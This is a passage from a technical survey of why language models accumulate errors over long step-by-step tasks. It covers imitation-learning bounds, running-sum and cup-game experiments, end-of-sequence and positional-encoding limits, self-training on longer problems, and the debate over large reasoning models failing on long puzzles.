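$$\frac{T}{2} + \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}$$

The running parity of a row of bits follows this formula exactly, because one slip makes every later entry wrong until another slip reverses it. On average, a model with a 1% error rate per step would get about half an entry wrong on a 10-bit row and about 29 wrong on a 100-bit row. Under teacher forcing, it would get an average of one wrong on the 100-bit row.

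The extra cost is smaller if the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the expert's later costs. If the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches by itself, the extra cost over $T$ steps is at most $uT\epsilon$. When the expert could always recover within a few steps, $u$ stays small and the extra cost grows only linearly with $T$.

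To train the learner for those situations, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on recordings of the expert, then acts by itself. The expert gives the correct action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again on the old and new data together. Repeating this gave better results than earlier methods on a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

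*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that without further assumptions, no method can avoid the quadratic penalty in the worst case, even if it can question the expert. But *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the penalty depends on whether all steps share one function. The table shows how the second paper's bounds on the loss grow with the number of steps, for a fixed number of training traces and an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation.

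| What counts | One shared function | A separate function for each step |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed total score, such as a point for the right answer | No growth | Linear |
| Every step | Linear | Quadratic |

The older analysis first bounded the average error per step and then multiplied it by the damage an error could do. Foster and colleagues analysed whole traces instead. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs needed no more recordings than shorter ones. Results for text generation were mostly similar, though less clear.

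This favors the reduction in the same way as the results on learning from traces by Joshi and Hanneke and their colleagues. It shares their limitations, since it assumes that the training runs are as long as the test runs and that some function in the family copies the expert perfectly.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested how long language models can keep repeating a simple step when they have nothing to plan and no facts to recall. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total. The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 (Alibaba) and Gemma3 (Google) families and did not allow them to write out any reasoning.

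All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Under the independent-error model, its accuracy averaged at most about 95.5% per turn. An accuracy of 99% would have given a horizon of 69 turns.

The first turn tests only part of the step, though, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number and repeat it. Better evidence that the models had the necessary skills comes from separate tests, where they were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers. When they were given the numbers and only had to keep the total, accuracy declined slowly over many turns. It declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers. The difficulty therefore lies in combining lookup and addition while keeping track of the total.

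Larger models completed more steps before failing, with no sign that the gains were shrinking. The task requires no stored facts, so the extra size must have helped in some other way. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger networks may contain several circuits for the same operation, whose errors average out. But a majority vote over several answers from a smaller model helped little.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

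The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so inherited wrong totals can't explain the decline. Two other explanations remained, that the text had become longer and that it contained mistakes.

To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that had a chosen error rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they added errors to the history, an effect they call self-conditioning.

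Since a wrong total is as familiar to the model as a right one, the problem seems to be the errors that came before it. A language model learns to predict likely continuations, so a long list of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. The same tendency helps when a prompt contains good worked examples.

Model size affected the two causes differently. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

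However, self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B's horizon was so short, because the horizon ends at the first mistake and the history contains no mistakes until then. Self-conditioning affects the steps after that, when the model would have to recover. It therefore weakens the reply to LeCun that errors can be corrected, while the harm from length weakens the claim that small gains in accuracy produce long horizons. If the error rate at step $t$ is $at$ instead of a constant, the chance of an error-free run of $t$ steps is about $e^{-at^2/2}$, so cutting $a$ to a hundredth makes the horizon only ten times longer.

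Gemma3-12B did better when its context included only the most recent turns, and smaller windows helped more. This works because the latest total contains all the information the model needs from earlier turns.

Thinking models, which learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, did not show self-conditioning. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the answers in their history were all wrong or all correct. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may train a model to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations, or earlier turns may affect the model less because the program deletes the reasoning from them. In the traces the researchers read, the models did not refer to their earlier answers. Presumably they recalculated the total from the list of words.

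Writing steps is not enough by itself, since errors in the history still lowered the accuracy of Gemma3 models that were prompted to write out their reasoning. This test is harder to interpret because the researchers had to invent the earlier reasoning as well as the answers.

### Thousands of steps in one turn

Sinha and colleagues also gave the models all the words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six words. The table shows the results for four thinking models from 2025 and the values the independent-error model implies.

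| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied errors | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 steps | 6,760 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 steps | 1,340 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 steps | 1,190 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps | 370 steps |

The implied error rates reflect only the errors that remained after any corrections the models made while thinking. They are also rough, because the researchers ran only 20 to 50 problems per model. Still, GPT-5's result is hard to reconcile with the claim that autoregressive models are bound to fail at any substantial length.

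A list of numbers can be added in parallel, so a single pass could in principle do this task. The researchers therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which probably need serial steps. The models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but they all did much better with it.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) measures how likely the smaller Qwen3 models are to make an error at each of many trivial steps. When the model wrote out a counter, it made no counting errors. However, in a 2026 test by Pai and Xian with 196 dependent tool calls, models lost count of the rounds when they had to track the number implicitly.

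Newer models still carry errors from one step to the next in practical work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests them on long data analyses in which each turn builds on earlier ones. Problems specific to long tasks caused 52% of the failures for GPT-5.4 and 69% for Kimi K2.6. The most common were cascade errors, in which the model handles the current turn correctly but starts from a wrong intermediate result, like continuing the cup game correctly from the wrong cup. Greater accuracy on the current step would not prevent these errors.

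Self-conditioning is harder to identify in practical tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three tests of AI agents and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning. Some agents, for example, kept repeating a search that had already failed. But a repeated mistake may have the same cause each time, so these figures don't establish that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

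### When errors add up and when they multiply

The running sum shows how often models err, but not how training on short traces determines what happens to an error in later steps. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, analysed a task simple enough to work this out mathematically.

Each problem gives $L$ examples, and the model has to find the $D$ weights of a linear formula that fits them. The teacher's trace comes from gradient descent. It starts with all the weights at zero and improves the estimate in $K$ small steps. Let $X$ hold the inputs of the examples and $y$ their outputs. The model sees the examples and the current estimate $s_k$, and predicts

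$$\hat{s}_{k+1} = s_k + \frac{1}{L}X\left(X^\top A s_k + \eta y\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the model only has to learn the matrix $A$. With $A = -\eta I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, the formula is exactly gradient descent. The term with $A$ then subtracts what the current estimate already explains, so the corrections shrink as the estimate improves. After training, the model applies its formula to its own estimates for many more than $K$ steps.

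What it learns depends on how many examples each problem has and on the total amount of training trace. With $M$ problems, Takanami and Pehlevan measure the latter by $\varphi = M(K-1)/D$. The first step of a trace doesn't count because it starts from zero, where $A$ has no effect. For small $\eta$ and large problems, they found four regimes:

| Examples per problem | Amount of training trace | Error on long runs |
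|---|---|---|
| Any number | $\varphi$ above both 1 and $D/L$ | Same as gradient descent |
| Fewer than $D$ | Somewhat less | Bounded |
| Fewer than $D$ | Less still | Grows exponentially |
| Fewer than $D$ | Very little | Grows quadratically |
| More than $D$ | $\varphi$ below 1 | Grows quadratically |

A model can learn from short traces a step that works at lengths never seen in training. With 96 weights and 60 examples per problem, learning such a step takes about 154 problems with two-step traces or 39 problems with five-step traces. The theory treats these as equivalent because the result depends on the number of different states from which the model was trained to take the step.

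To see why the failures differ, take a single direction in the space of weights. Let $z_t$ be the estimate in this direction and $c$ the input from the examples. Then

$$z_{t+1} = r z_t + \eta c$$

Suppose $\eta c$ is 0.1. If $r$ is 0.95, the estimate settles at 2. If $r$ is 1, the model adds the same amount at every step, and the estimate reaches 10 after 100 steps. Its squared error then grows with the square of the number of steps. Takanami and Pehlevan call this error accumulation. If $r$ is 1.05, the estimate reaches 261 after 100 steps and keeps growing exponentially, which they call error amplification. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* similarly distinguishes errors that add up from errors that multiply.

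When each problem has few examples, more training trace can at first make long runs worse. A model trained on very little trace makes little use of its current estimate, so $r$ is 1 and errors add up. With somewhat more trace, it uses the estimate more, but each problem shows the effect of $A$ in only some directions. The model can fit the training steps with a matrix that is wrong in the other directions, where its corrections may push the estimate further away and make $r$ greater than 1. With enough trace, only the right matrix fits the training steps. When every problem has more than $D$ examples, this intermediate stage doesn't occur, because the model learns the correct update in some directions and no update in the rest.

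Takanami and Pehlevan found the same pattern of low, then high, then low error when they trained small attention networks without fixing most of the weights in advance, but the two kinds of growth were harder to tell apart with ordinary softmax attention. They also suggest that the theory may explain why Ren and colleagues (2026) saw language models get worse and then better during training on long traces. This is speculative, because the theory's model passes on exact numerical vectors, whereas a language model writes discrete tokens. If a network is only slightly unsure that the next cup is B, it still writes B, and the small error disappears. Amplification is a greater risk when the written state is a number that later steps multiply.

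### Detecting a mistake and repairing it

To correct an error, a model has to detect it and then recover the right state. Some errors are visible in the state itself, such as a cup order with two Ds. But if the model swaps the wrong pair of cups, the resulting order is still valid, so the model can detect the mistake only by checking that order against the previous line and the list of swaps.

Checking can also introduce errors. Suppose 10 lines in a trace of 1,000 are wrong, and a check catches 90% of wrong lines but also flags 2% of correct ones. It then flags 9 wrong lines and about 20 correct ones. The model may get some of those 20 wrong when it redoes them, unless it is more reliable than it was the first time.

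A model that finds a mistake immediately can fix it by redoing one step from the previous line, but if it finds the mistake hundreds of steps later, it has to locate the last correct line or start again.

Sinha and colleagues prompted models to check the previous total at every turn and, if necessary, add up the whole history again. This made Gemma3 models more accurate at first, but the checks took up so much text that the models ran out of context sooner. Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, similarly reports that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without outside information. Running a program or a proof checker provides such information, because the result doesn't depend on how the model reads the trace.

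A more direct remedy is to train on corrected mistakes, as DAgger does. But in a written trace, the correct label for a wrong state is ambiguous. Suppose the true running total is 140, the model has written 150, and the next number is 7. The label 157 teaches the model to add correctly from its own total, which gives it practice with more states but leaves the answer wrong. The label 147 teaches it to repair the total, which it can do only by adding up the list again. For a long list, that may be too much for one forward pass, in which case the repair needs written steps of its own.

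Only the second kind of label makes the penalty in Ross and colleagues' bound small, because an expert that always continues from the wrong total never corrects the error. A program can produce either kind of label for sums and cup games, but in a proof someone would have to find the error and write the correction.

Reinforcement learning avoids the need for labels by rewarding a correct final answer, regardless of how the model recovers from mistakes. Sinha and colleagues cite work from 2015 onwards that uses reinforcement learning to train language models to react to their own mistakes. Thinking models don't self-condition, which is consistent with this approach but doesn't establish that the training taught them to repair errors. They may have recomputed the total instead of relying on earlier steps that contained errors. Foster and colleagues found no general theoretical advantage in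 letting a learner question an expert about the learner's mistakes when all steps share one function. They still expect such feedback to help in practice, for reasons that the usual assumptions are too coarse to capture.

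## Traces that stop at the trained length, and training that extends them

A model can apply every swap correctly and still fail a long game, because it must also write as many steps as the problem needs and then stop (the sixth premise). A model trained on five-swap games might stop after its fifth line, skip from the sixth swap to the ninth, or write the same line over and over. It might also go wrong at the twentieth line only because no training text was that long.

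The final answer is wrong in all these cases, as it would be after a bad swap, but the trace usually shows which error occurred. If every line follows from the one before and some swaps are left over, the model stopped early. If a line is correct for a later swap, the model skipped one. If a line fits no remaining swap, a tester can put the same order and the same swap into a short game. If the model gets the step right there, the length of the text caused the error, rather than the step itself.

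### The decision to stop

A language model ends its output by writing a special token, the end-of-sequence marker. If every training game has five swaps, the marker always comes after the fifth line, so stopping after five lines fits the data as well as stopping when the swaps run out. Training on games of one to five swaps rules out always stopping after five lines, but the data still fit a rule of never writing a sixth line.

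Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, separated a model's ability to write the right content from its ability to stop in the right place. They set the probability of the end marker to zero, let the model write past the length of the correct answer, and cut the output at the best point. They trained a second set of models on data without the marker.

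One of their tasks was SCAN, in which a model translates a command into a robot's actions. "Walk left twice", for example, becomes turn left, walk, turn left, walk. The models trained on outputs up to a cut-off length and were tested on longer ones, of up to 48 actions. The table gives the median share, over five runs, of outputs that transformers got exactly right.

| Longest output in training | Model decides when to stop | End marker forbidden | Trained without end marker |
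|---|---|---|---|
| 22 actions | 0% | 53% | 58% |
| 26 actions | 0% | 76% | 82% |
| 32 actions | 35% | 66% | 82% |
| 36 actions | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With a cut-off of 36 actions, the transformers got every output right when they didn't have to decide where to stop and none right when they did, so stopping was their only problem. With a cut-off of 22, almost half of the outputs were wrong even without the marker, because about 80% of the test commands contained a pattern such as "walk around left thrice", which takes 24 actions and so never appeared in training. These commands therefore also tested the fourth premise.

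A model forced to continue past its end marker can do worse than one trained on the same problems without the marker. Newman and colleagues ran the same test on LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. With a cut-off of 22 actions, the LSTMs got 16% right with normal stopping and 18% when forced to continue, but 61% after training without the marker. Learning to predict the marker had changed how the network handled the rest of the output. Once the marker became the most likely next token, the network's internal vectors stayed in one small region, and the forced output repeated the last action or added unrelated ones. So if a model writes nonsense when forced to continue, the end marker may be the reason, and training on the same short problems without it might still teach the step.

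In another task, LSTMs had to close nested brackets in the right order. In one version, the training sequences had up to 228 brackets and the test sequences had about ten times as many. Models scored 68% when trained with the marker and 98% when trained without it. In the models trained with the marker, the internal vectors drifted with the position in the sequence, apparently because the network was tracking when the sequence would end. On longer sequences, the vectors drifted outside the range covered in training.

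A model without an end marker never stops, so it needs another rule for when to stop. For the brackets, a simple classifier applied to the network's vectors could identify where a sequence might end, even at ten times the trained length. Removing the marker did not consistently improve German-to-English translation, perhaps because ordinary sentences contain other cues to their length.

Each line of a trace can include the information the model needs to decide when to stop. If each line lists the remaining swaps, for example, the model can stop when the list is empty, however many lines it has written. Zhou and colleagues' counting model used this kind of rule when it compared the last number with the target. Such a rule also guards against the opposite failure, in which a model never finishes. On Tong and colleagues' pigeonhole problems, about half of the traces reached the token limit without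 giving an answer.

### Positions that training never used

Attention ignores token order, except that each position can only use information from itself and earlier positions. Most transformers therefore add a position encoding, which represents where each token is or how far apart two tokens are. If the training examples end at position 500, the network has not been trained on position 501.

In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) compared four common positional encodings with no positional encoding. They trained models of about 107 million parameters from scratch on ten tasks, including addition, sorting and parity. Most training problems had up to 20 items, and test problems had up to 40.

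| Encoding | How it marks position | Results beyond the trained length |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Adds a vector for each position to the token's vector | Poor |
| Rotary | Rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position | Poor |
| ALiBi | Lowers attention scores in proportion to distance | Middling |
| T5 relative bias | Adds a learned score for each distance, with one shared score for all long distances | Good |
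| None | Leaves order to be worked out from which tokens each position can see | Best overall |

At the trained lengths, the models were perfect or nearly perfect on most tasks, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference. GPT-3 used a version of the absolute encoding that learns a separate vector for each position, and a model that does this has no vector for positions beyond its limit. The T5 scheme avoids this problem because all distances above a threshold share one score, so every distance in a longer text has a trained score.

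Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that the first layer of a transformer without positional encoding can recover each token's position, and that later layers can use the distances between tokens. The construction for the cup game did something similar by averaging over a start marker. After training, the attention patterns of models without positional encoding most resembled those of models with T5's scheme.

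The choice of encoding still mattered when models wrote out their steps. The researchers divided each line of a trace into five parts (the input to the step, the calculation, its result, updated values such as the carry, and the remaining input) and trained models on formats that left out different parts. Traces helped only with addition, whatever the encoding or format, and the best format varied from task to task. A trace also makes the text longer, which uses up the trained positions sooner, so training problems with traces had at most 8 items instead of 20.

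On addition with full traces, the two best schemes attended both to nearby tokens and to tokens far back. ALiBi attended mostly to nearby tokens, and the absolute and rotary encodings spread attention more evenly. A step often needs both kinds of lookup, since the latest result is close by and the next digit of the question may be far away. This may also be why Hou and colleagues' mix of short-range and long-range attention heads worked so well for their Turing programs, where neither kind of head has to handle an unfamiliar distance.

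A pretrained language model's limit depends on the length of its pretraining texts rather than the length of the fine-tuning problems. In a preliminary test, Kazemnejad and colleagues fine-tuned models with more than a billion parameters on the same kinds of task and found no difference between position encodings, because the models had already trained on much longer texts. But on text longer than the 1,024-token training context, the model with rotary encoding stopped predicting well, while the models with ALiBi or no encoding kept working up to almost twice that length.

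A tester can check for a position limit by putting a short problem at the end of a long text. If the model now fails, the step itself can't be the cause, though the extra text may distract the model as well as shift the positions. In a related test, Anil and colleagues used padding to give the model some practice at every position during training. Large errors remained, so unfamiliar positions could explain only part of the failure.

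### When the number of steps becomes part of the pattern

A model can also learn the number of steps itself as a fixed part of the task. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models to transform short strings of letters. One operation, F1, replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet. The other, F2, moves the first letter to the end. A trace with both operations looks like this:

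```
A P P L   F1 F2
N C C Y   F2
C C Y N
```

Models trained only on problems with two operations solved new two-operation problems but failed almost completely on problems with one or three. Replacing some of the two-operation training problems with one-operation problems improved the models' performance on one operation and worsened it on two.

In one published error, the model seems to have done the step correctly and then repeated it. It had been trained to apply F1 twice and was asked to apply it once to AABD, which gives NNOQ. It wrote some stray letters, then NNOQ, and then gave AABD as its answer. F1 shifts each letter by 13 places, half the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original string, and AABD is the right answer to the two-step problem.

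Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and is not genuine logical inference. They support this with a bound on the test loss:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible loss, $n$ the number of training examples and $1-\delta$ the probability that the bound holds. $\Delta$ measures how much the training and test problems differ, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If no test length occurs in training, $\Delta$ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least $2B$. Since no loss can exceed $B$, the bound then holds for every model, including one that solves all the longer problems. The support for their conclusion therefore comes from the experiments.

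Most of these experiments used models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, trained from scratch on nothing but letter strings. To check whether pretrained language models fail in the same way, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two of them, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on two-operation problems. Both scored 100% with two operations and 0% with one. With three operations, LLaMA3-8B scored 0% and Qwen3-14B 0.26%. Larger models with broad earlier training can therefore fail in the same way. But these tests come from the same team and use the same task, and fine-tuning took 24,000 updates with 128 examples each, or about three million examples counting repeats. The results show the effect of very narrow training on a large model and don't establish how such a model reasons without it.

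In Atom-Task, by contrast, Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on three-step chains, and it still solved 79.3% of nine-step problems. So training on a single length doesn't always limit a model to that length. One possible reason for the different results is that a two-step trace has only one intermediate line, always followed by the answer, so the model never sees one intermediate line lead to another. A three-step trace shows an intermediate line leading to another and then to the answer. Liang and colleagues also used only 1,666 chains, which gave the model less opportunity to memorise a fixed template. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

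Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three and five letters. In one example, the model answered a five-letter problem with four letters. Padding the training examples to a fixed length didn't help, but packing them together and cutting them into segments did. Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the wider range of text lengths the model then sees.

### Letting the model label longer problems

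The most direct remedy is to train on longer problems, but this requires correct solutions to them. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) had the model produce these solutions itself. They first trained it on short problems with correct answers. In each later round, the model solved slightly longer problems, and they removed suspicious answers and trained it again on the old and new data together. Half of the training examples came from the newest data.

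Most of their models had 14 million parameters and no position encoding. In each round, they typically solved 50,000 new problems.

| Task | Longest problems with correct labels | Filter | Length reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, last digit first | 16 digits | None | 100 digits, nearly perfect |
| Copying or reversing a string | 10 digits | None | More than 120 digits |
| Addition in the usual order | 10 digits | Length | 70 digits, above 98% |
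| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | Length and voting | 9 × 9 digits, nearly perfect |
| Finding a path through a maze | 9 moves | Voting | About 30 moves |

Without a filter, the last three tasks went wrong. Ordinary addition collapsed within ten rounds, and accuracy on 6 × 6 multiplication was 13.7% after seven. Most of the wrong multiplication outputs were too short, often because the model had skipped one or more intermediate steps. This failure of the sixth premise can be detected without knowing the right answer. For multiplication, Lee and colleagues discarded every output more than 10 tokens shorter than the longest in its batch.

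The second filter was a vote among several models trained from different random starting points. On multiplications of 5 by 6 digits, five models were right 31% of the time on average, but answers on which at least four of them agreed were right 93.3% of the time, because independent mistakes rarely produce the same wrong number. Such a vote can discard most of the data. If five models were each right on 31% of problems, independently of one another, at least four would be right on only about 3.5%. The loss matters little when a program can generate as many problems as needed. A vote can't remove errors that the models share, such as leaving out the same step, which may be why voting and length filtering worked best together.

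For mazes, the researchers also tried a checker with access to the layout. Checking that every move followed a real connection helped more than checking only that the path ended in the right place. Voting did about as well as the checker.

Over successive rounds, the models could handle problems increasingly far beyond their latest training length. On copying and last-digit-first addition, this margin grew roughly linearly when each round added one digit. A schedule that uses the whole margin can therefore take larger and larger steps. For multiplication, a faster schedule reached 10 × 10 digits in 19 rounds instead of 41. In the faster runs on copying and addition, however, the researchers chose the new lengths by measuring accuracy against correct answers, which wouldn't be available for problems that nobody could already solve.

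### When wrong labels take over

Errors in one round become training data for the next. Let $e_r$ be the share of wrong answers in round $r$, and suppose that

$$e_{r+1} = b + a e_r$$

where $b$ is the error rate that slightly longer problems would cause even after training on correct labels, and $a$ is how strongly the wrong labels carry over. Take $b$ as 0.1% and start with no wrong labels. If $a$ is 0.5, the share settles at 0.2%. If $a$ is 1.2, it reaches about 19% after 20 rounds and keeps rising. A filter that removes nine out of ten wrong answers reduces $a$ from 1.2 to 0.12, and the share stays close to 0.1%.

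Lee and colleagues observed such a collapse and call it an error avalanche. They added artificial errors to the training data for last-digit-first addition to test how many the process can tolerate. The models tolerated errors up to a threshold and then failed, and the threshold was higher after 20 rounds than after 5. Answers with missing digits or digits off by one did more harm than random numbers of the right length. This is consistent with the small effect of random corruption in Atom-Task, because random answers, unlike dropped digits, follow no rule that a model could learn.

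The quality of the first self-made labels also matters. The researchers trained ten models on sums of up to 10 digits, then had them label 11-digit sums. Models that were less than 98% accurate on these got worse as they trained on more of their own answers, while for the better models the number of answers made no clear difference. Further training didn't correct old mistakes. A model's accuracy on 19-digit sums it had labelled wrongly fell over later rounds, although it could still improve on longer sums by treating its earlier mistakes as exceptions.

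### A proof that the length can double

Huang and colleagues proved that a process of this kind can work for following one ball through rearrangements of the cups, the task in which irrelevant lines dilute the model's attention. At stage $k$, the model trains on traces of length $2^k$ that it labelled itself, after which it can solve problems of length $2^{k+1}$. Ten stages would take it from 4 steps to 4,096. It reaches length $d$, where $d$ is the size of the vocabulary, after a number of stages proportional to $\log d$. The set-up allows no longer problems, because each line needs its own name.

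The theorem applies to the simplified one-layer transformer described earlier. Training can change only two parts of its attention matrix, which compare the name in the latest line with the names elsewhere. The vocabulary must be very large, and the number of cups must grow far more slowly than the vocabulary.

When Huang and colleagues measure success, they give the model the correct earlier lines and average its accuracy over the steps, so a high score doesn't mean the model could write a long trace without an error. They also ask for exactly as many lines as the problem needs, so the model never has to decide when to stop. The theorem therefore covers only finding and applying the right step in a longer text, which is part of what Lee's models had to do.

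Their experiments support the doubling. After several rounds of doubling the problem length and training on its own traces, a small transformer did as well on rearrangements of five objects as it did on the six-position dial without this extra training.

### Reinforcement learning and the token budget

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers resembles Lee's loop, except that a program checks the answers instead of a vote. It can also make a model's traces longer if longer traces lead to correct answers more often. But training normally sets a token budget, and an attempt that runs out of tokens before giving an answer earns no reward, so training also favors traces that fit within the budget. A larger budget at test time helps only if the model keeps making progress beyond the length it trained with.

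In *The Markovian Thinker*, the model that reasoned in chunks kept improving when it reasoned past its trained length, while the ordinary version levelled off. The chunked version processes only a limited stretch of its reasoning at a time, so it encounters no unfamiliar positions and has little information about how much it has already written. Results from Kazemnejad and colleagues and Newman and colleagues suggest that both properties could help, but the experiment didn't test these explanations.

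Rewards also get rarer as problems get longer. A model that gets 99% of its steps right and never repairs an error solves 67% of 40-swap games but almost no 4,000-swap games, so training on the longer games would have almost no correct solutions to reinforce. Like Lee's loop, reinforcement learning therefore needs problems that get longer gradually.

### What the model can't supply

Each remedy depends on something from outside the model. Forbidding the end marker works only if someone knows how long the answer should be or has another stopping rule. A new position encoding means changing the network and usually retraining it. Reinforcement learning needs a program that can check answers. Lee's loop needs only a crude filter, but a length filter relies on problems of the same size having solutions of about the same length, which is true of sums but not of proofs.

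The problems must also come from outside, since Lee's models generate only the solutions. A program can produce 50-digit sums as easily as 5-digit ones and sort them by length, but nobody can order theorems in the same way before proving them. Small differences in the order matter. Multiplication failed when both numbers grew from five digits to six at once, so the researchers lengthened one number at a time, by a single digit.

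A model has to solve some problems slightly longer than those it was trained on before it can improve by training on its own answers. Written steps made this possible for multiplication. When Lee and colleagues left them out, accuracy on longer numbers was too low for this self-training to begin.

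## Large reasoning models on long puzzles

Most of the experiments so far used small transformers or fine-tuned a model on a single task. Large reasoning models, also called thinking models, have been trained on so much text that nobody can list the problems it contains. A tester can still choose a puzzle with simple rules and set how many moves the solution needs, to check whether these models can repeat an easy step.

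In an early test of this kind, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (*Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, 2024) prompted language models with worked examples of how to rearrange stacks of blocks. The examples helped when they closely matched the type of problem, but the benefit shrank quickly once the stacks were taller than those in the examples. These models had not had the training that produces long reasoning traces.

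### Four puzzles and a collapse

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested large reasoning models on puzzles because scores on published mathematics problems are hard to interpret. For example, models did worse on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one, although people did better, so the models may have been trained on the older problems.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
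|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of $N$ disks to another of three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^N - 1$ |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $N$ red and $N$ blue checkers on a line with one gap, only moving forward | $(N+1)^2 - 1$ |
| River Crossing | Ferry $N$ actors and their $N$ agents across, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
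| Blocks World | Rearrange $N$ blocks into a given stack | Roughly proportional to $N$ |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, each with and without long reasoning, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Most could write up to 64,000 tokens. The researchers ran 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move. Any valid solution counted, even if it wasn't the shortest.

On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves.

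The models' reasoning grew longer with the size of the puzzle at first, but near the point of collapse it began to shrink, although the models had plenty of tokens left. This drop was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models run into a fundamental limit as problems get more complex.

The number of moves didn't predict which puzzles the models could solve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) but failed at River Crossing with three pairs (11 moves). Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web. Another difference is that a simple rule gives the next move in the Tower of Hanoi, whereas River Crossing with a small boat requires a search, which the argument about repeating an easy step doesn't cover.

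### Output limits and impossible crossings

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), attributes the collapse to the design of the experiments. Lawsen says an AI model, Claude Opus, wrote most of this short comment.

One complaint is that long solutions exceed the output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens fits the full list of moves for 12 disks but not for 13. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the models failed at eight disks, where the list takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that they failed well below the limit but argues that they chose to stop early, citing one that wrote it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

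That would be a failure of the sixth premise, and it may help explain why the reasoning got shorter. It doesn't explain the wrong moves, because stopping early leaves moves out without making the earlier ones wrong. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025), a replication, had models work through the puzzle in stages, and they still struggled at around eight disks.

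Lawsen was right that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the original tests marked models wrong for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases and pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

The replication reports that models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs once the tests contained only solvable cases. A puzzle that large needs a boat that holds at least four people, which makes it much easier. One pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others across, one pair at a time, so that every actor is always with their own agent. The solution repeats this one easy step, so its length hardly matters. No such routine exists for three pairs and a boat that holds two people.

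Lawsen also objects to the Blocks World prompt, which asked for the shortest solution. Finding the shortest solution is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large cases, although finding a nearly shortest one is easy. The simulator accepted any valid solution, but the models did not have that information.

### Writing a program and following one

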